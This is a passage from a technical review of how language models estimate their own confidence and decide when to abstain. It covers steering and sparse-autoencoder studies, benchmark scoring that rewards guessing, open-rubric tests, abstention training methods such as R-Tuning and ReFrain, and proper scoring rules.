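Gemma underweights its confidence, since an extra 10 points of confidence make up for only 6.6 points of threshold. GPT-4o overweights its confidence, with 10 points making up for 18, but its baseline tendency to abstain is so strong that it still abstains far too much. At 60% confidence, its T₅₀ is −97.6 + 1.80 × 60, or about 10%, so it would decline half of these questions even when told to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure.

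DeepSeek's 76%, which looks almost perfect, applies to questions with a difficulty score of 0, those that GPT-4o always gets wrong. For a question of average difficulty, the same regression gives about 96%, so DeepSeek would often answer when it should abstain.

Telling a model to answer only above a confidence threshold is also a poor substitute for applying one to its confidence directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the instructed threshold T. A user who asks for answers only above 90% confidence expects at least nine in ten to be right. If accuracy starts near the forced-choice 63.7%, it would still be well below 80% at that threshold.

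The probabilities GPT-4o gave to the real options during this run predicted abstention almost perfectly, and T added very little once they were known. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence measured at this point already includes the decision whether to abstain, so they rely on forced-choice confidence. The same reasoning counts against the mediation analysis, which used probabilities from a run in which Gemma could abstain.

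### Prompts and penalties

With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, and the instructed threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that led Gemma to abstain on every question at that threshold.

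This is reasonable if the aim is to study how Gemma abstains when it does abstain. But the results for Gemma describe one prompt, picked because it made the threshold work, and with a different prompt the threshold may have no effect. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions in the free-choice run, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore doesn't cover models that rarely abstain.

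Models may do worse still when they have to work out the threshold themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told several leading models the penalty for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a high penalty calls for a high threshold and many abstentions, but the models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was extreme, and their scores collapsed. Their stated confidence rightly didn't change with the penalty, since the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one, but they failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain.

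The two studies are compatible. Comparing confidence with a number in the prompt is easier than deriving that number from a penalty, and Kumaran and colleagues also chose prompts that encouraged abstention.

### What self-reported confidence adds

All the confidence figures so far in this comparison come from token probabilities. In their supplement, Kumaran and colleagues also had the four models rate their own confidence. These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. But they predicted abstention about as well as token probabilities did. The table gives the pseudo-R² for the free-choice run. Every regression includes difficulty, retrieved text, topic and wording.

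| Model | Neither | Token probability | Self-report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |

Each score contributes something the other lacks. Self-reports still helped after the researchers recalibrated them against known answers, so their benefit is not just a matter of scale.

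Gemma is the oddest case. Its self-reported confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53), but it was the better predictor of when Gemma would abstain. The link between Gemma's self-reports and its abstentions therefore mostly doesn't reflect whether the answer is right, which would help explain why abstaining improved its accuracy so little.

The hidden states support the same conclusion. The researchers recorded them during the forced-choice run, just before Gemma answered, and used them to predict whether it would later abstain on the same question. After adjusting for both kinds of confidence, the hidden states still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Adjusting for the probabilities of all four options, or of the three rival options, lowered this only to 0.75.

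Gemma's hidden states contain information that correlates with abstention and that neither confidence score captures. This information doesn't seem to be knowledge of the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict correctness from the same hidden states, and what it added to the two confidence scores predicted abstention at about chance level (AUROC 0.51). But the probe was weak even at predicting correctness (AUROC 0.59), so it could have missed some of that knowledge. They leave open what the extra information is.

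### Recognising a name

Familiarity could also explain why a model abstains. A model could decline to answer because it doesn't recognise the person in the question, before it has any answer to be confident about. None of the alternatives to confidence that Kumaran and colleagues tested measures familiarity directly, though retrieved text may come close.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, an earlier family of models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, as Hasanov and colleagues did with LLaVA, to search for features that were active only on known items or only on unknown ones.

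The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of item. One was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan". Another was active on the film *12 Angry Men*, but *20 Angry Men* activated the feature for unknown items instead.

These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-item feature in the chat version of the 2B model, it declined nearly every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. When they edited the model's weights so it could no longer write to that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-item feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model. The added vectors were also about twice the size of the hidden state, compared with at most 6% of its size in the Gemma 3 steering, so the weight-editing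 experiment is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction.

The features also influence recall. Certain attention heads, parts of the network that move information between tokens, normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-item feature made these heads attend less to the name. A failure to recognise someone could therefore both lower the model's confidence and make it abstain, so confidence and abstention would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

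Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with the opposite starting point. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar to the model, "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers. It replies "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, such as chess.

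This mechanism is weak because it responds to the name, while the question is about a particular fact. If a model has read a lot about a ferry company, the company's name may be enough to suppress the default, even when the question is about a 1987 timetable the model has never seen. Once the model starts to answer, it will produce something plausible.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The known-answer features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague of theirs with a less familiar name.

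The evidence for this account of half-known people is thin. It comes from tracing a few prompts in one model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the corresponding experiment worked in Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues can't settle the matter because they discarded every item between known and unknown, where these errors should occur.

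In a separate experiment on questions that the model had tried to answer, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature is normally active on text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So even when the model answered, its activations contained some information about whether the answer would be wrong, beyond whether it recognised the name.

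Recognition and confidence may both affect abstention, and how much each matters probably depends on the question format. In a multiple-choice question, the model can compare the options, which helps it form confidence before it decides whether to abstain. In Kumaran and colleagues' data, Gemma's hidden states at the end of the question, before it had read the options, did not predict its later confidence. They did weakly predict abstention, with an AUROC of about 0.6 after controlling for confidence. Recognising a name would produce this small effect, but so would recognising the type of question.

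A direct test would be to ask the model several questions about a person it knows only a little about, including some it can answer and some it can't. If abstention depends on the name, the model should decline all of the questions about equally often. If it depends on confidence in the answer, the model should mostly decline the questions it would get wrong.

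## What scoring and training teach models about their own errors

During training, a model learns when to answer and when to decline, and both stages of training can teach it to guess. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give good answers, and choose between versions partly by benchmark scores.

### Facts that appear once

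Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even if the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that guesses a date that wasn't in its training text will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

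How often a model gets facts wrong in this way depends on how many of them are rare. Suppose 1,000 statements about birthdays include 200 about people who appear nowhere else in the collection. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives the next statement about a 20% chance of being about someone new. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate the text, so if the text nearly always gives a date, the model will too, even for people who weren't in its training data. It will therefore get about 20% of the birthdays wrong.

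For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training statements. The third term matters unless N is large. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for a hundred million.

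The last term, δ, measures the difference between how often the model gives responses it considers fairly probable and how often those responses appear in the training text. A model that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no errors, and the bound would still hold because δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense, which concerns the text it produces. Its confidence in its answers, which matters for a threshold, can still be well calibrated, with 80% of its 80%-confidence answers right.

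The birthday result follows from a more general one that links producing true statements to recognising them. A language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If this classifier is tested on half true statements and half random false ones, the model's error rate when it writes must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The factor of two arises because false statements make up only half of the test, so each one that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate, while the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|.

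Rare facts are only one source of error. Models seldom get national capitals wrong, because these appear repeatedly in the training text. But models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications also appear in the training text several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and don't penalize errors. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore improves a model's expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, the preprint of the 2026 paper), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues imagine a model that always admits uncertainty and a copy that guesses instead, and the copy scores higher.

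The 2026 paper examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of its small models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues adapted. The first three rows below come from the post, and the rest follow from them.

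| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Share of answers that are right | 46% | 24% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 51 more and gets 49 more wrong. The newer model therefore scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points. But at a penalty of 1 point, both models score worse than one that never answers.

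This comparison doesn't show how well gpt-5-thinking-mini chooses which questions to decline, because the two models may have learned different facts. Kalai and colleagues provide better evidence in the 2026 paper, where they reran the test on each model with and without an instruction to make its best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction led to about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more correct ones.

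When GPT-5-mini had to guess, about 9% of the answers it had previously withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it had volunteered, assuming the volunteered answers stayed much the same. It was therefore quite good at choosing what to withhold. It was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both had to guess, 21.8% against 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead in the ordinary test came from its greater willingness to guess.

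### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* tests, in which the prompt states how errors and abstentions are scored. A question might add that a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and an abstention earns nothing, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt instructs the model to guess. The threshold follows from the penalty by Chow's rule, and the prompt includes it so that the model does not have to calculate it. A test can also give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Deducting 3 points for an error sets the same threshold, 75%, as awarding three-quarters of a point for an abstention.

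To find out which kind of test would encourage developers to reduce errors, the researchers tried a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores on 4,326 questions, without and then with the remedy.

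| Model | No penalty, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

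The remedy lowers every score in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. But it raises every score under open rubrics, which state the scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt such remedies.

The comparison in the second column is less convincing than it looks because it tests a different remedy. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This helps a little but doesn't reduce guessing. The third column also shows that the original remedy helps as soon as errors lose a point, whether or not the model is told about the penalty.

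Stating the scoring rules mainly helps the models without the remedy. Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22 because it abstains more when told that errors lose points. An open rubric therefore also tests whether a model can adapt to the penalty for errors, which a hidden penalty can't do.

### Is scoring the main cause?

The argument explains why someone who picks models by accuracy would end up with models that guess. It doesn't show that this is the main reason models guess. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks usually measure a model after training, so they can affect it only through developers' decisions.

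Kalai and colleagues reply that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but their experiment changed only prompts and the steps around the model. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one loses points for wrong answers.

Models also guess even when the prompt states the penalty for an error. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency to answer despite heavy penalties. The models may have learned their habits under scoring without penalties, which gave them little reason to learn how to use a stated one. Because this explanation is plausible, only training experiments can settle the matter, not evidence from prompts.

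Stated penalties are also artificial, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model might do well on tests that state the penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model can work out how serious an error would be.

Some models have become much better at abstaining since the preprint appeared, and scoring has changed too. One of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that Google model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Developers who want a high place in this ranking now have a reason to reduce guessing. The improvement is therefore at least consistent with what Kalai and colleagues would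 predict, although it may seem to count against their argument if accuracy scores still dominate.

### From AbstentionBench to AA-Omniscience

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models on AbstentionBench and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at this, even in mathematics and science, the subjects used for that training. A carefully written prompt increased abstention, but the researchers did not think it fixed the underlying problem.

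The newer test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the leading models of late 2026 differ widely on it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

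These figures do not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The formula excludes right answers, including lucky guesses.

A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still give mostly reliable answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best results overall, got 79% of the questions right. Its net score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, was 67 out of 100, so about 12% of its replies were wrong and 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%, but only about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

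A model can also have a low hallucination rate while poorly distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get half of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90 at random. On average, it gets 5 right and 5 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 5/95, or about 5%, close to Gemini 4 Argon's, even though it declines questions at random and half of its answers are wrong.

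This concern arises in practice with very small models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that can answer very few questions can get such a result by declining nearly everything. OpenAI argues in its post that recognizing its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori, for example, can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some has to judge each question separately. But the small model's task is then also much easier, so a low rate is less of an achievement.

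A fall in the rate is better evidence when accuracy holds steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without the loss of accuracy seen in some other models. But GPT-6 Astra may also know more than its predecessor, and its extra right answers could make up for right answers it now withholds. Checking this would require making it answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

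The results also don't show that the problem AbstentionBench found has gone away, because AbstentionBench uses unanswerable questions and AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts. A model could learn to decline obscure factual questions and still answer when the question itself is faulty.

### Teaching models to express doubt

The most direct way to teach abstention is to train on examples of it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed an early version of this method:

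1. Ask the model the questions in a training set and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Add a statement of certainty to each example, "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. Train the model on these examples.

The labels are specific to each model. This is an advantage over a fixed list of hard questions, because an example that trains one model to express doubt might train a better-informed model to withhold a correct answer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues found that the trained models could also express doubt on other tasks, which they describe as a general skill.

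This kind of training can also make a model lose some of its correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) measured this loss for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. The study used MM-UPD, the collection of multiple-choice questions in which the right option has been removed, all the options have been replaced or the image has been swapped, so the right response is "none of the above".

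Zhang first trained the model to answer ordinary questions from the collection. This corrected 57 of its answers on the test set but made 29 correct ones wrong. It also slightly lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, from 56.4% to 54.6%, as one would expect from training that rewards only answers.

### Setting a budget for lost answers

Zhang's method, ReFrain, then adds abstention without changing the model again:

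1. A probe reads the logits of the model's first output token and scores how answerable the question looks. It learns from 1,354 labelled examples.
2. On a separate set of questions, the method finds the highest threshold that loses no more correct answers than a chosen budget allows. With 2,406 answerable examples and a budget of 0.5%, that is at most 12.
3. If a new question scores below the threshold, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

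ReFrain can therefore withhold an answer but never change it to another option. The table compares it with other ways of adding abstention to the same trained model. The test set has 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable items, many of which repeat a question with the options in a different order.

| Method | Declined when unanswerable | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
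| None | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

CLIP-UP EmbLoRA trains the model further and gives it an extra signal about whether the image and text match. After this training, the model failed on 62 answerable questions it used to get right but corrected its answers to 41 others. Its overall accuracy on answerable questions therefore fell by only 0.37 percentage points, which barely reflects the new failures. Ordinary abstention training also lost 34 of the 57 answers that the model had just learned.

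In the last row, the same probe at its default threshold declines far more unanswerable questions but loses 298 correct answers. The best threshold depends on how much a lost answer matters to the user.

Zhang also tried ordinary confidence in place of the probe, declining questions whose highest option probability fell below a threshold. With the 0.5% budget, this method declined 59.34% of the unanswerable questions and lost 14 correct answers. Confidence was evidently less effective at identifying these faulty questions than a probe trained to recognise them.

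When ReFrain isn't allowed to lose any correct answers, it has a guarantee based on the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. Its threshold is set using 183 groups of images. If a new group is exchangeable with them, the chance that ReFrain loses any correct answer in it is at most 1/184. The guarantee doesn't cover images from another source or the 0.5% budget.

In a test on new science diagrams, ReFrain with the 0.5% budget lost none of the correct answers among 912 answerable items and declined 66.05% of the unanswerable ones. Ordinary abstention training did somewhat better. It declined 4.90 percentage points more of the unanswerable items, and although it lost four correct answers, it corrected five errors.

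ReFrain's results may partly reflect clues in the wording. Using only the text, He and Chen could tell about 90% of the time whether an MM-UPD question was unanswerable, and Zhang altered the science questions in the same three ways. The method also doesn't address ordinary mistakes. The trained model gets about 13% of answerable questions wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe for faulty questions to catch those errors.

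### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train confidence on every question, including those the model gets wrong for ordinary reasons. The model tries many answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive as an accuracy-only benchmark.

Suppose instead that the model also reports a confidence q, and that its answer has a probability p of being right. Let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score charges the squared difference, (q − y)². On average, the model pays

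p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore has the lowest expected penalty when it reports its true chance of being right. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If p is 0.7 and the penalty is the distance between q and y, an honest report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.30. Training with this penalty would teach the model to report certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong. With the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1.

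The Brier score is not enough by itself, because a model can earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that always gives wrong answers and reports 0% confidence in them. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the Brier score with a reward for being right:

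reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model honestly reports q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately absurd one earns 0. Simply switching to the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would not work. With natural logarithms, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, so the absurd answer would again be the better choice.

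This reward is closely related to open-rubric tests. Suppose a test picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the system answers whenever q is above t, its average score over all thresholds is

qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ [1 + y − (q − y)²]

This is the same reward apart from the constants. Training on it amounts to training for open-rubric tests at every threshold at once, if the system then uses q to decide when to answer.

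Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Their result provides some of the training evidence missing from the argument about incentives, although it concerns the confidence models report more than their tendency to guess.

A proper scoring rule also rewards discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21. If it can separate its answers into one half with a 90% chance of being right and another with a 50% chance, and reports those probabilities, its average penalty falls to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. But the rule can't supply information that the model lacks. If the model can't distinguish some right answers from wrong ones, the best it can do is report the group's average success rate for each answer.

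### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what information models use after this kind of training. They trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how well they would do on it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Some came in both four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in all.

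For each question, the researchers defined two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. *Accuracy* is the probability of the correct option. *Output consistency* measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option.

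Suppose a model gives 14:40 a probability of 0.94 and each of three other sailing times 0.02. Its consistency is 0.79 regardless of when the ferry actually sails. Its accuracy on this question is 0.94 if the ferry sails at 14:40, but only 0.02 if it sails at 14:10.

Yax and colleagues trained small additions to each network, together with a probe on its final hidden state, to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual accuracy. A network with these additions could predict accuracy but could no longer answer questions. For each dataset, the training and test questions came from different categories, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

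Before training, the models wrote out their confidence as a number, and its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.04. The trained probes reached 0.73, and the correlation improved for every model and dataset. The researchers acknowledge that part of that gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe. Even with a correlation of 0.73, the predictions account for only about half of the variation in accuracy.

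When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was roughly right on questions it answered well, but still far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

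Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The researchers suspected this was because the arithmetic test was so similar to the training questions. Its category fell between others the models had seen, such as easier and harder calculations. They therefore tested every trained model on all five datasets. The last column below shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency.

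| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on more arithmetic, but on other questions their confidence followed consistency instead. The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains part of the change but leaves much of it unexplained.

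The ability to track consistency also appeared earlier in training. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. They infer that the probe doesn't simply read consistency from the final output, where it is easy to compute.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues interpret these as two kinds of self-assessment. Tracking consistency resembles first-person knowledge because the model uses its own state, namely how strongly it favours one option. This information is available for any question, which would explain why the ability transfers so well.

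Tracking accuracy resembles third-person knowledge. Someone who had watched the model do thousands of calculations could learn that it usually fails at long multiplications, without seeing its internal state. The model seems to learn the same kind of thing from its training examples. A model that always gets a certain kind of sum wrong can learn to predict failure on those sums, including ones it would otherwise answer confidently. But experience with multiplication doesn't help it predict how it will do in ophthalmology.

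The tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues also fit this account. A classifier that read only the question predicted the models' medical errors better than a probe on their hidden states did. The classifier, unlike the probe, had trained on medical questions. A direct test of the third-person reading would train a separate model to predict another model's accuracy. The separate model should predict that accuracy about as well as the model itself does on questions close to the training data, and worse on distant ones.

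The two readings also explain why the more general signal misses a false answer that the model gives with high confidence. Suppose a model gives one option nearly all of its probability on each of 100 unfamiliar questions, and 85 of these answers are right. If it has no other information to tell the answers apart, it minimizes a squared-error penalty by predicting a 0.85 chance of being right for every one. That prediction is perfectly calibrated for the group but much too high for the 15 wrong answers. Because all 100 answers have the same score, any threshold releases or withholds all of them.

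More training on the same kind of question wouldn't necessarily help with this. A model can learn a false claim from its training text in the same way as a true one, and both can produce equally concentrated probabilities. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from the inside, but their experiments don't prove this because they only tested small models that answered multiple-choice questions directly. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning could reveal that a high-confidence answer contradicts something else the model has learned.

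The results suggest that anyone deploying a model should train and test its confidence score on questions from the intended use. A port that uses a model to answer timetable questions, for example, should collect the model's mistakes on timetables, because a score trained on general knowledge will probably reflect only how strongly the model favours its answer. When new kinds of question come up, the port would still need a check that doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs, such as looking up the current timetable.

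## Whether the confidence is the model's own uncertainty

Suppose a port office logs a model's answers about departure boards. A clerk notices that the model does badly on handwritten boards and in December, and writes a short program that predicts the model's mistakes from the question and the date. The predictions may be very good, and the office could set a threshold on them. But they would not change if the model became more confident in its answer while the question and the date stayed the same.

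A score that describes the model's own uncertainty has to depend on the model's state, such as how strongly it favours 14:10 over other sailing times. When that state changes, both the score and the model's behaviour should change with it. Predicting errors accurately is not enough to establish this, because the clerk's program may also do so.

### Forecasting a model's errors from outside

One model can predict whether another model's answers are right about as well as that model can itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether an answer to a general knowledge question was right. The two models predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If each model had private information about its own errors, it should have done better than the other on its own answers.

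Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide the advantage of using a model's own hidden states. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. Over full test sets, the model's own states predicted this little or no better than the other model's. But the two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so information that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

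They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now did better than the other model's in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics there was still no advantage. The size of the factual gap is hard to interpret because, on these questions, one model is right whenever the other is wrong, so any information in the other model's states about its own success leads to the wrong prediction. But that handicap exists only if hidden states contain information specific to one model, so the result counts against the view that they contain none.

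Even a probe on a model's own states is a program outside the model. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three things that are easily confused. A system may *contain* information about its errors, meaning that someone examining its internal states could recover it. It may *use* that information to decide which conclusions to keep. And the information may be *available* to the part of the system that judges whether those conclusions are justified.

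Ashuach and colleagues' probes show that the information is present in the model. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as the steering experiments on Gemma, and showing that it is available to the model requires evidence from the model's own assessments. Information can be present without being available. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that internal activations predicted which errors a model could correct, while its observable signals, including its verdict on its own answer, did not.

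### Do language models have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a *credence*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers who write that a model is 75% confident mean it literally, whether models have credences, and whether current methods could measure them.

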